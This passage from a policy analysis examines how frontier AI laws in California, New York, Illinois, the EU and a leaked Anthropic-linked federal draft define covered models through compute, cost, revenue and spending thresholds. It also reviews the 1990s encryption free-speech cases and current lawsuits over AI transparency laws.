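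After the main run, the developer fine-tunes the model and applies reinforcement learning. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), reports that this later work once took about 1 percent of a model's training compute and that industry observers now put it at 10 to 20 percent. In the example, this work brings the total to 9.3×10^25 at 10 percent and would take it past 10^26 at 20 percent.

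Suppose the developer also used 8×10^24 FLOP to generate 4 trillion of the training tokens with another model of the same size, and 2.1×10^25 FLOP on an earlier attempt that it abandoned a quarter of the way through. Whether this is a frontier model under a 10^26 FLOP rule now depends on which of these items the rule counts.

### What belongs in the total

California counts compute from the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". New York and Illinois do the same. None of the three laws mentions failed runs or synthetic data (training text written by a model).

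The EU's AI Act counts the compute used in "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, and gives synthetic data generation as an example. The act does not mention abandoned training runs.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a stricter approach in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would count everything a project uses, including discarded branches and the training of any teacher model, because a developer could otherwise move most of its work into whichever category the law exempts. They cite DeepSeek's low cost figure for its V3 model, which left out the cost of R1, the stronger model whose answers helped train V3. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole.

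| Work | FLOP in the example | California, New York, Illinois | EU | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.4×10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.9×10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless done only to reduce risk |
| Writing private synthetic data | 0.8×10^25 | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts |
| Abandoned run | 2.1×10^25 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the act | Counts |
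| Total of the items that clearly count | | 9.3×10^25 | 1.01×10^26 | 1.22×10^26 |

If the law counted the compute from every failed training run, two companies could build identical models and only the one whose first attempt crashed would be covered. But a company that trains ten variants and keeps the best has used all ten to produce its model, even though it can describe nine of them as discarded. A reasonable rule would count any run that helped the developer choose or improve the final model, and leave out work repeated because a machine broke down.

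Casper and colleagues would leave out of the compute count any open models and data that a developer gets free from someone else. Their reasons are that information about the compute behind them is often missing and that everyone can already use them. The exemption would not cover anything the developer itself had released within about the previous six months, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and restart its count from zero. The state laws, by contrast, include the original training run even when another company did it.

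They would also exempt work done only to reduce risk, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemized report that auditors could check. California has no such exemption, so safety fine-tuning counts toward its threshold, though it rarely takes enough compute to matter.

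How to count the compute used for a merged model remains unsettled. If a company trains two models with 6×10^25 FLOP each and averages their weights, the merged model took 1.2×10^26 FLOP to produce. California's law refers to "the original training run", in the singular, so the company could argue that only one run counts. The EU's wording looks broad enough to include both. A drafter could settle the matter by counting each run that contributed weights once, so that a company merging two fine-tuned versions of the same base model would not count the base model's training twice.

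Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two harder cases. A model might keep learning after release, so that every conversation is partly training. A developer might also use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then use it to train a new model below the threshold. They expect that states with nearly identical laws will treat such cases differently, and that companies will arrange their accounts to stay just under the threshold.

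These problems affect only models near the threshold. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP is above 10^26 on any method of counting. For models close to the threshold, regulators could accept reasonable estimates, as financial auditors do for the value of assets that nobody has recently sold.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The 10^26 figure first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote a fuller definition. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, because a small specialized model might help someone design a pathogen.

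The Center for Data Innovation points out that no model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP at the time. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that supporters of the figure wanted to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3. No research had found that models become especially dangerous at that level. The Commerce Department used the number again in a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration abandoned that May.

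EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. The Commission said at the time that this covered the most advanced models, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The EU therefore chose to start with companies already in the market, while the United States chose a threshold that initially covered no developers and gave all of them advance notice.

### How SB 1047's definition changed

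Successive versions of SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, used both main ways to keep a compute threshold from becoming outdated. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The version the state senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

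Because the clause was tied to 2024, it described a fixed level of ability. As training methods improved, it would have covered models trained with less and less compute, without any amendment. But it had a flaw that similarity clauses in drug law do not have. The Analogue Act compares a new drug with an existing one. If Grok 3, released in 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, then no such model existed in 2024, and developers would have had to guess how well one would have performed.

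The May version offered some relief to developers that the definition covered by mistake. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a forum post about an early draft, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it determined that its model could not cause massive harm. The developer had to explain its reasoning to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

After opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the state assembly amended it several times. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the final version, which dropped the equivalent-performance clause. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud prices when training began. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but only the legislature could have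 changed the cost floor.

The performance clause, an "or" condition, widened the bill's coverage to include strong models that needed little compute, while the cost floor, an "and" condition, narrowed it by excluding models that needed a lot of compute but had become cheap to train. At $2 an hour for each chip, and the chip speed assumed above, a 10^26 run costs about $139 million and meets both the compute and cost tests. If the price fell below $1.44, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it. At $1 an hour, a developer could use 1.4×10^26 FLOP without being covered. The amendment therefore raised the compute threshold automatically as computing got cheaper, while better training methods were producing more capable models from the same amount of compute.

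The final bill also set thresholds for companies that fine-tune someone else's model. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, produced a new covered model. Below either threshold, the result was only a "covered model derivative", and responsibility stayed mainly with the original developer. At the prices above, 3×10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million, so the $10 million floor would have made no difference until prices fell by three quarters. The compute threshold is close to the EU's later one-third rule when the original model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, but the EU's threshold is about 11 times higher when the original used 10^27 FLOP.

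Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but has no performance clause, cost floor or separate threshold for fine-tuning.

### The threshold drifts both ways

A fixed compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time, depending on what the legislature wanted it to identify.

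If the law is meant to identify the frontier, it covers too much as time passes. Developers of notable models increased their training compute four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At that pace, the frontier moves up tenfold in roughly a year and a half. Epoch AI forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Kumar and Manning forecast with 90 percent confidence that there will be between 103 and 306 foundation models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

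Both forecasts extend past trends, so they could be far off if chips, power or money run short. Crowell & Moring's estimate of only a handful of models above 10^26 in July 2026 suggests growth may be slower than Epoch AI expected, although companies often keep their compute secret. The burden is also smaller than the number of models suggests, because one company may own a dozen and write a single safety framework for all of them.

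If the law aims to identify a fixed level of danger, a fixed compute threshold will cover too little as time passes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have contributed about as much as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer needs a tenth as much compute to reach the same ability after two and a half years. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when Biden signed the order, would have taken about 10^25 by the spring of 2026. The estimate is rough and may not hold for newer methods, but *Beyond FLOPs*, an article on the law firm Cravath's website, also notes that leading laboratories have trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones.

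Compute used to answer questions makes the problem worse. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it replies and does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about a hundred times as many, and none of them count toward any training threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that training o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, took close to 10^26 operations, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, and together they may be as dangerous as one large model.

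Counting this compute toward the threshold would not help. A popular model can use far more compute on answers over its lifetime than its developer used to train it, so the total would mostly measure how many customers it had. A regulator would do better to require that safety tests let the model use plenty of compute on each answer.

### Closing the gaps

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get more capability from less training compute. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, reuse one to train another, expand a small trained model into a larger one, or use more compute when the model answers.

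The state laws already include fine-tuning in the training compute total. Their phrase "other material modifications" probably also covers expanding a model, for example through sparse upcycling, which copies parts of a trained model to turn it into a mixture of experts. The total mostly leaves out reuse through distillation and entirely leaves out longer thinking. Better accounting can therefore fix about half of the problem, leaving the rest to a power to designate models, like the European Commission's.

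Casper and colleagues suggest that a law cover any model that exceeds either a compute threshold or a cost threshold. Training data written by a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while data written by experts is expensive but takes none. A developer that switched from one kind of data to the other to stay under one threshold would therefore move closer to the second. SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded both a compute and a cost threshold, so a developer could have avoided it by staying under either one.

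Another proposal is a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. The law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a rule would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas a fixed threshold would capture a growing number each year.

Like the EU's relative test of capability, this would keep the group small but let models drop out while they are still dangerous. A single enormous run could immediately free every other company from the rules. Developers would also lose some certainty about whether they were covered, since the largest run may be secret and they can't know whether a rival is about to finish a bigger one. Most of these difficulties would go away if a regulator published the figure once a year and models already covered stayed covered, but then the number of covered models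 would grow again. The relative line suits duties that only the leaders should bear, such as giving the government early access, but it is a poor way to decide who must report accidents.

### Revenue as a second filter

California counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year toward the $500 million test that triggers its heavier duties. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. Google DeepMind's total therefore includes the revenue of its parent, Alphabet. If a large company owns a minority stake in a start-up, its revenue usually doesn't count toward the start-up's total, because it does not control the start-up.

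California's test includes revenue from any source, so a bank that trained a frontier model would count as large even if it earned nothing from AI. That seems right, since the bank could easily afford to write a safety framework.

The main objection to a revenue threshold is that a capable developer may have little revenue. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, California would not require it to publish a safety framework. Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales rose from nothing to billions in one year would stay exempt from the heavier duties until the following January.

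The revenue test does not seem to protect anyone at present, because a framework costs little compared with a training run of this size. The companies it exempts are mostly well-funded ones that have not started selling. The test will be more useful if computing becomes so cheap that small firms routinely exceed 10^26 operations.

A spending test would answer the objection better. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, would cover companies that earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A company without customers could qualify through its spending, but the $1 billion threshold could miss a developer that uses a few hundred million dollars very effectively.

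### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage mainly on the company itself. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending removes the one-year delay in California's test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicines. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug takes years to develop and stays the same once it is on the market. Banks change their products constantly, and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Some of the worst risks have little to do with any one model. For instance, a foreign government could steal a secret training method, or an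 employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, such as when one can act on its own and the other can explain how to make a pathogen.

They also argue that triggers based on dangerous capabilities give a company a reason not to look for those capabilities, since finding one would bring it under the law. A trigger based on budget does not create this problem.

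A spending threshold would also cause disputes. The sample statute defines the covered research partly by its aim of producing a model whose adaptability or reasoning is "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company could argue for years about whether a project had that aim. Accountants would also have to decide how to divide the cost of a data center between research and serving customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The list of leading companies probably does change more slowly, but their budgets can grow very quickly, and a dollar figure would then cover firms well behind the frontier.

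A company test also misses efficient developers. DeepSeek's costs for V3 would be far below $1 billion even if they were several times the published figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine the two approaches, using a model to trigger duties that apply to everything risky the company does. The state laws already partly do this, since the frameworks they require from large developers cover matters such as security and internal use. This combination is better than a company test alone, as long as the compute threshold is low enough to cover developers that spend little.

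### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" and warned that the law might miss some powerful models. In June 2026, it proposed a lower threshold of 10^25, combined with the company-size test. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft with a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a revenue test of $500 million. The draft has two tiers. Anyone who has trained a model above the compute threshold, or has started to, is a frontier developer. The threshold is a tenth of the one used in both California and the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft.

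David Sacks, the former White House adviser, criticized the number the day after the leak. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that compliance costs could give better-funded laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

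Safety advocates disliked the draft for different reasons. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) raised three objections, none of them about the compute threshold: evaluators could certify themselves, the government would find it very hard to block a dangerous model, and the bill would override state laws without letting the Commerce Department write stronger standards later.

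Anthropic's published reply focused on the advocates. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the wording on state laws. Cimino also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the draft's "risk thresholds", which came directly from California law, as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Those thresholds are the numbers of deaths and dollars that make a harm catastrophic, so this was not a concession on 10^25.

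Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting rules that burden its smaller rivals even before the draft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in August that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The company-size test is the best support for that answer. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), a Chinese commentary, counted only five firms that would meet both tests in the June proposals: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The number may be somewhat higher, since Amazon and Microsoft also train large models and have the money, but the tests would still exclude most of Silicon Valley.

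Sacks has a stronger case against the leaked draft, because its lower tier depends on compute alone. At the prices used above, a 10^25 run costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. How much the rule would hurt them depends on what it requires of developers in the lower tier. If they only had to publish a short report with each model, as smaller frontier developers do in California, the cost would be modest.

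The 10^25 threshold no longer describes the frontier, but it is about right for the ability that worried the Biden administration in 2023, if algorithms have improved as fast as the nine-month estimate implies. A company with more than $1 billion to spend on AI research has very likely trained a model above both 10^25 and 10^26, so the choice between them hardly matters for the largest developers, though it does for small ones. Congress could answer most of Sacks's objection by applying every duty only to developers that meet both the compute and company-size tests, as Anthropic's June proposals did. That would leave out a small company with a dangerous model, unless the regulator could also designate a developer based on tests of its models.

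## Writing exemptions and meeting free-speech challenges

A legislature that writes a definition broad enough to cover nearly all dangerous items will also cover items it does not want to regulate, so it relies on exemptions to exclude them. In the early 1990s, the US munitions list covered any software capable of keeping information secret, wording that includes the chip in a bank card. The State Department had to exempt nine types of encryption, including smart cards and products for financial transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

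An exemption needs a definition too, and people will argue about its limits. American export officials controlled software but not printed books. During the 1990s, three men asked courts whether the government could require a license to export code on a disk or a website when anyone could export the same code on paper without one. Their cases are the closest American precedents for a law that restricts the publication of an AI model.

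### Karn's floppy disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes printed source code for several ciphers. Source code is the form of a program that programmers write and read. Other software translates it into object code, which a machine can run. Within three weeks the department replied that the book was not subject to its export controls. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. The department ruled that the disk was a munition, saying it was not an exact copy of the book because each program was in its own file.

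Karn sued after two appeals within the State Department failed. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list. Karn argued that the bar protected only the list's wording, and that a judge could still decide whether the list covered his disk. Richey answered that every disappointed exporter would then go to court. If no court can correct an agency's interpretation, the agency can change what a vague definition means without changing its text, which is hard on anyone bound by it.

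Richey could still consider Karn's constitutional claims, but he rejected those too. Under the First Amendment, the government may restrict conduct that includes speech if it has an important aim unrelated to the ideas expressed and restricts no more speech than that aim requires. Richey found that officials controlled the disk because machine-readable code made it easier for foreign intelligence targets to use encryption. Karn objected that the ciphers were already available abroad or were weak enough for the NSA to break. Richey called this a foreign policy dispute that was not for a court to settle.

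The distinction between book and disk had some practical basis, because typing in hundreds of lines of code without a mistake takes time and some skill. Whether it took enough time to matter was a question of fact. After an appeals court sent the case back, a second judge ordered a hearing on whether the disk and the printed code differed materially for someone building a working encryption system. The government relaxed its rules before the court decided.

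Encryption export controls exempted printed source code, which gave programmers a way to export the software itself. In 1997 the company behind PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed the source code of its new version in a set of books totaling more than 6,000 pages and exported them legally. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and released a working copy of the program. Officials had foreseen this risk and reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan, but that left authors unsure whether any printed code was exempt.

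### Bernstein's license to publish

Daniel Bernstein invented a cipher called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish it in an academic paper, as source code, and as a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a license for all three. He sued, and a district judge ruled for him, first against the State Department and then against the Commerce Department, which took over most encryption licensing in 1996.

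Bernstein argued that the license requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech, because an official can silence someone by not answering a request. On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed with him, two to one.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Fletcher first considered whether source code is expression. She reasoned that cryptographers use it to explain ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, and that colleagues can compile it to test whether an idea works. The government argued that code also controls a machine. Fletcher rejected the argument that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should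 not let the government license speech.

She then considered how officials decided applications. They could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which put almost no limit on their discretion. A licensing system for speech can survive if it sets a short, fixed deadline, allows prompt review by a court, and makes the government responsible for going to court and proving its case. The encryption rules had none of these safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not ask a court to review the decision.

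Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people use the code to protect their messages and hardly anyone uses it to express an idea. Judge Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in the dissent, according to Internet Library, a site that summarizes internet cases.

The ruling lasted less than five months. Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. In January 2000 the larger panel returned the case to the original three judges because the rules had changed. The following month the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code. People still cite Fletcher's opinion to argue that code is speech, and her reasoning is good, but lawyers cannot rely on it as precedent.

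### Junger's website

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department said he needed licenses for the programs but could freely export a textbook chapter containing encryption code. A district judge rejected his challenge in 1998, calling source code "inherently functional".

In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because code is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. But it said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. National security might justify the restriction if the government showed that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules were lawful.

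*Junger* is therefore the only one of the three cases with an appeals court ruling still in force. It settled, for four states, that source code is protected speech. No appeals court decision still in force resolves whether the government could require a license to export source code, and none of the three cases settled how the First Amendment applies to object code.

### From permission to notice

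The Commerce Department's rules of January 2000 removed most of the conflict. People could post publicly available encryption source code online without a license or a technical review if they sent the department a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. The exemption did not cover code that required royalties for use in commercial products. In October the department extended similar treatment to free object code compiled from such source code.

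The department gave up the power to stop publication but still learned what people were publishing. A programmer who sends an email when posting code does not have to wait for approval, so officials cannot delay or censor it. The change also ended the different treatment of paper and disk that Karn had complained about.

### Are model weights speech?

A government might want to require a license before a developer publishes a model's weights, because publication lets anyone run the model. The developer would probably argue that the license requirement is a prior restraint. Both sides have decent arguments, and the 1990s cases do not settle the question.

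The best argument for protection is that researchers publish weights for many of the reasons Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle. Other scientists can use the weights to run the model, check a paper's claims and study how the model reaches its answers. They can't do these things as well from a written description. Fletcher valued source code partly because it allowed this kind of testing. A licensing office could also favor some publishers over others, for example by refusing a license to a company whose chatbot criticized the government.

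The argument against treating model weights as protected speech starts from Fletcher's view that source code is distinctive because people write it for other people to read. A training program, rather than a person, produces the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, and engineers can explain what only a small part of them do. Weights therefore look more like object code, which Fletcher's reasoning about human readers does not cover.

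Like a model, a music file is a long string of numbers that nobody can read, and it is certainly speech. But the comparison is weaker than it first appears, because a musician chose the sounds in the file, while a model's answers depend largely on questions its publisher has never seen. A developer does, however, choose some of a model's character through fine-tuning.

The most likely result is a compromise like the one the Second Circuit reached in 2001, after Hollywood studios sued a website for posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did. If courts treated model weights the same way, the government would have to prove a real harm and show that it had not restricted much more speech than necessary.

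In a free-speech challenge, the definition of a frontier model would become evidence. A license requirement based only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be awkward to defend, because the figure began as a placeholder. A test result showing that a particular model could break into defended networks would be much better evidence. The law should also state that it does not cover papers, training code or discussions among researchers, all of which have a stronger claim to free-speech protection than model weights.

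Any licensing system for weights should include the three safeguards that Fletcher listed. The draft bill tied to Anthropic comes close to the third, because the government would have to persuade a court before it could halt a model. Safety advocates dislike that requirement, but it is the feature most likely to keep courts from striking down the law.

### The January 2025 control on model weights

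The United States briefly adopted an export control on model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the United States and close allies could use an exception to the license requirement. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published model, because foreign buyers could download the better one anyway.

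The exemption for published weights avoided the prior restraint problem. The department also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. But the rule let a company publish its weights to everyone, including the Chinese military, while requiring permission to send them to a single firm in India. The first American proposal on intrusion software had the same flaw.

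Few companies would give away a frontier model just to avoid applying for a license, but a government that subsidized its developers might. Publishing one very strong model could have exempted every weaker closed model in the United States from the control. The second exemption also required someone to decide which of two models was more powerful, and therefore which abilities to compare.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it, so nobody found out how the exemptions would work.

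### Open models in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source license, and publishes its weights, architecture and information on how to use it, does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

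Developers often call a model open even when its license restricts its use. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines deny the open-source exemption to models whose licenses allow only research or noncommercial use, or require customers above a certain size to ask for permission. Meta's Llama licenses require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license, so those models would apparently not qualify. Without these exclusions, any developer could have claimed the exemption by publishing its weights while still controlling who used them.

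The three American state laws have no general exemption for open models. California's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights triggers a transparency report just as selling access does. The EU and the states are right not to exempt frontier models for being open. Publishing the weights makes a very capable model harder to control, so openness should not excuse it from testing. Small open models should face less paperwork, because outsiders can examine them for themselves.

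### A duty to report

Bernstein's argument does not apply to a law that requires a company to publish information, because such a law does not stop the company from releasing anything. But the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that a court might use. The two that are easier for a law to meet are named after Supreme Court cases about advertising.

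| Standard | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | A compelling interest and a law written as narrowly as possible; few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Required commercial statements that are factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest and no undue burden; most laws pass |

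Courts have lately been less willing to apply the most lenient standard. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. It did the same with a law requiring online services to assess the risks they posed to children, because companies had to give opinions about what was harmful. Courts have even rejected required warnings that a chemical might cause cancer when scientists disagreed about the risk.

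The first test for AI is a lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The summaries must include when the developer first used each dataset and whether it used synthetic data. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025. xAI argues that the law compels speech, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

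Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. According to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied the *Central Hudson* standard and said it was too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its speech claim.

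The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A broad ruling in its favor could threaten the public reporting that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expects the state to win. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, from a free-speech institute. The brief argues that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

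According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, Bernal's order distinguished disclosure to the public from reporting to the government. He classed AB 2013 as public disclosure, for which the Ninth Circuit starts with strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. The frontier laws require both. Incident reports and New York's summaries of risks from internal use go to the state, so they should be safer from this type of challenge.

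Some of what developers must publish is plain fact, such as a model's release date and supported languages. A summary of the model's catastrophic risks is more open to a free-speech challenge, because it requires judgment and uses the state's definition of catastrophe. A state can argue that the developer is only describing tests it has run and policies it wrote itself. The 2024 ruling on social media suggested that a law may require companies to disclose their existing policies. If courts reject that argument, the state could instead have developers send the risk summaries only to the regulator, though the public could then no longer check them.

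California also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, which helps counter xAI's second argument. A company could abuse this to hide embarrassing results, so the law requires it to describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Lawsuits against the state frontier laws

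No lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to have been filed by early December 2026, and none is known against SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Large developers would gain little by fighting these requirements, since most already publish similar documents. The New York and Illinois laws are also not yet in force. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), and a company that dislikes the law may wait to see what the unit asks for.

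A challenger could borrow arguments from xAI's other case. On April 9, 2026, the company sued over a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, raising claims of free speech, interference with interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The Justice Department joined two weeks later, arguing that the law would force developers to discriminate by race and sex (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law. By July Colorado had repealed the law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

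The equal protection argument has no obvious use against a law about catastrophic risk. A vagueness argument is more promising. Courts demand more clarity from a law that affects speech, and a challenger could point to the phrase "substantially modified version", which all three laws leave undefined. A state could easily fix this by defining the phrase.

### Research exemptions

Drug schedules burden research because they control possession. An American scientist who wants to study a Schedule I drug needs a DEA registration, a research plan that health officials have reviewed, and secure storage.

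Delays can last years. David Nutt, the neuroscientist whose report on nitrous oxide the Court of Appeal refused to admit, said in 2016 that his team took 32 months from winning a grant to giving the first patient psilocybin, a hallucinogen found in some mushrooms, in a British trial for depression. Licensing was only one cause, since a trial on patients also needs ethical approval and a supply of the drug made to medical standards.

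The HALT Fentanyl Act kept the registration requirement but reduced some of the waiting. Besides the 30-day notice for scientists who are already registered, it gives the DEA 45 days to act on a new applicant whose project has qualifying funding or FDA permission. One registration can cover several sites of the same institution in a city or county. If the government adds a drug to Schedule I while a registered scientist is studying it, the scientist can continue the work by applying within 90 days. This rule is especially useful with a class definition, which can immediately make a laboratory's existing samples illegal.

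Under encryption controls, American cryptographers also risked penalties for discussing advanced work with foreigners, even at a conference in the United States. The government did not announce until September 1999 that foreigners working for American firms would no longer need a license to work on encryption.

Frontier AI laws place duties on developers, so a scientist who studies someone else's model usually needs no exemption. The exemptions mostly concern who counts as a developer and when a model counts as released. The EU AI Act excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. California does not treat a model as deployed when the developer shares it mainly for others to help develop or evaluate.

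Both are reasonable, since requiring a public report before an outside tester could see a model would discourage testing. But a company could describe thousands of early customers as evaluators and postpone its transparency report for months. The word "primary" in California's exemption would let the state challenge this if the customers were using the model for ordinary work, but the state would first have to find out that they were. A limit on the number of testers or the length of the sharing period would be easier to enforce.

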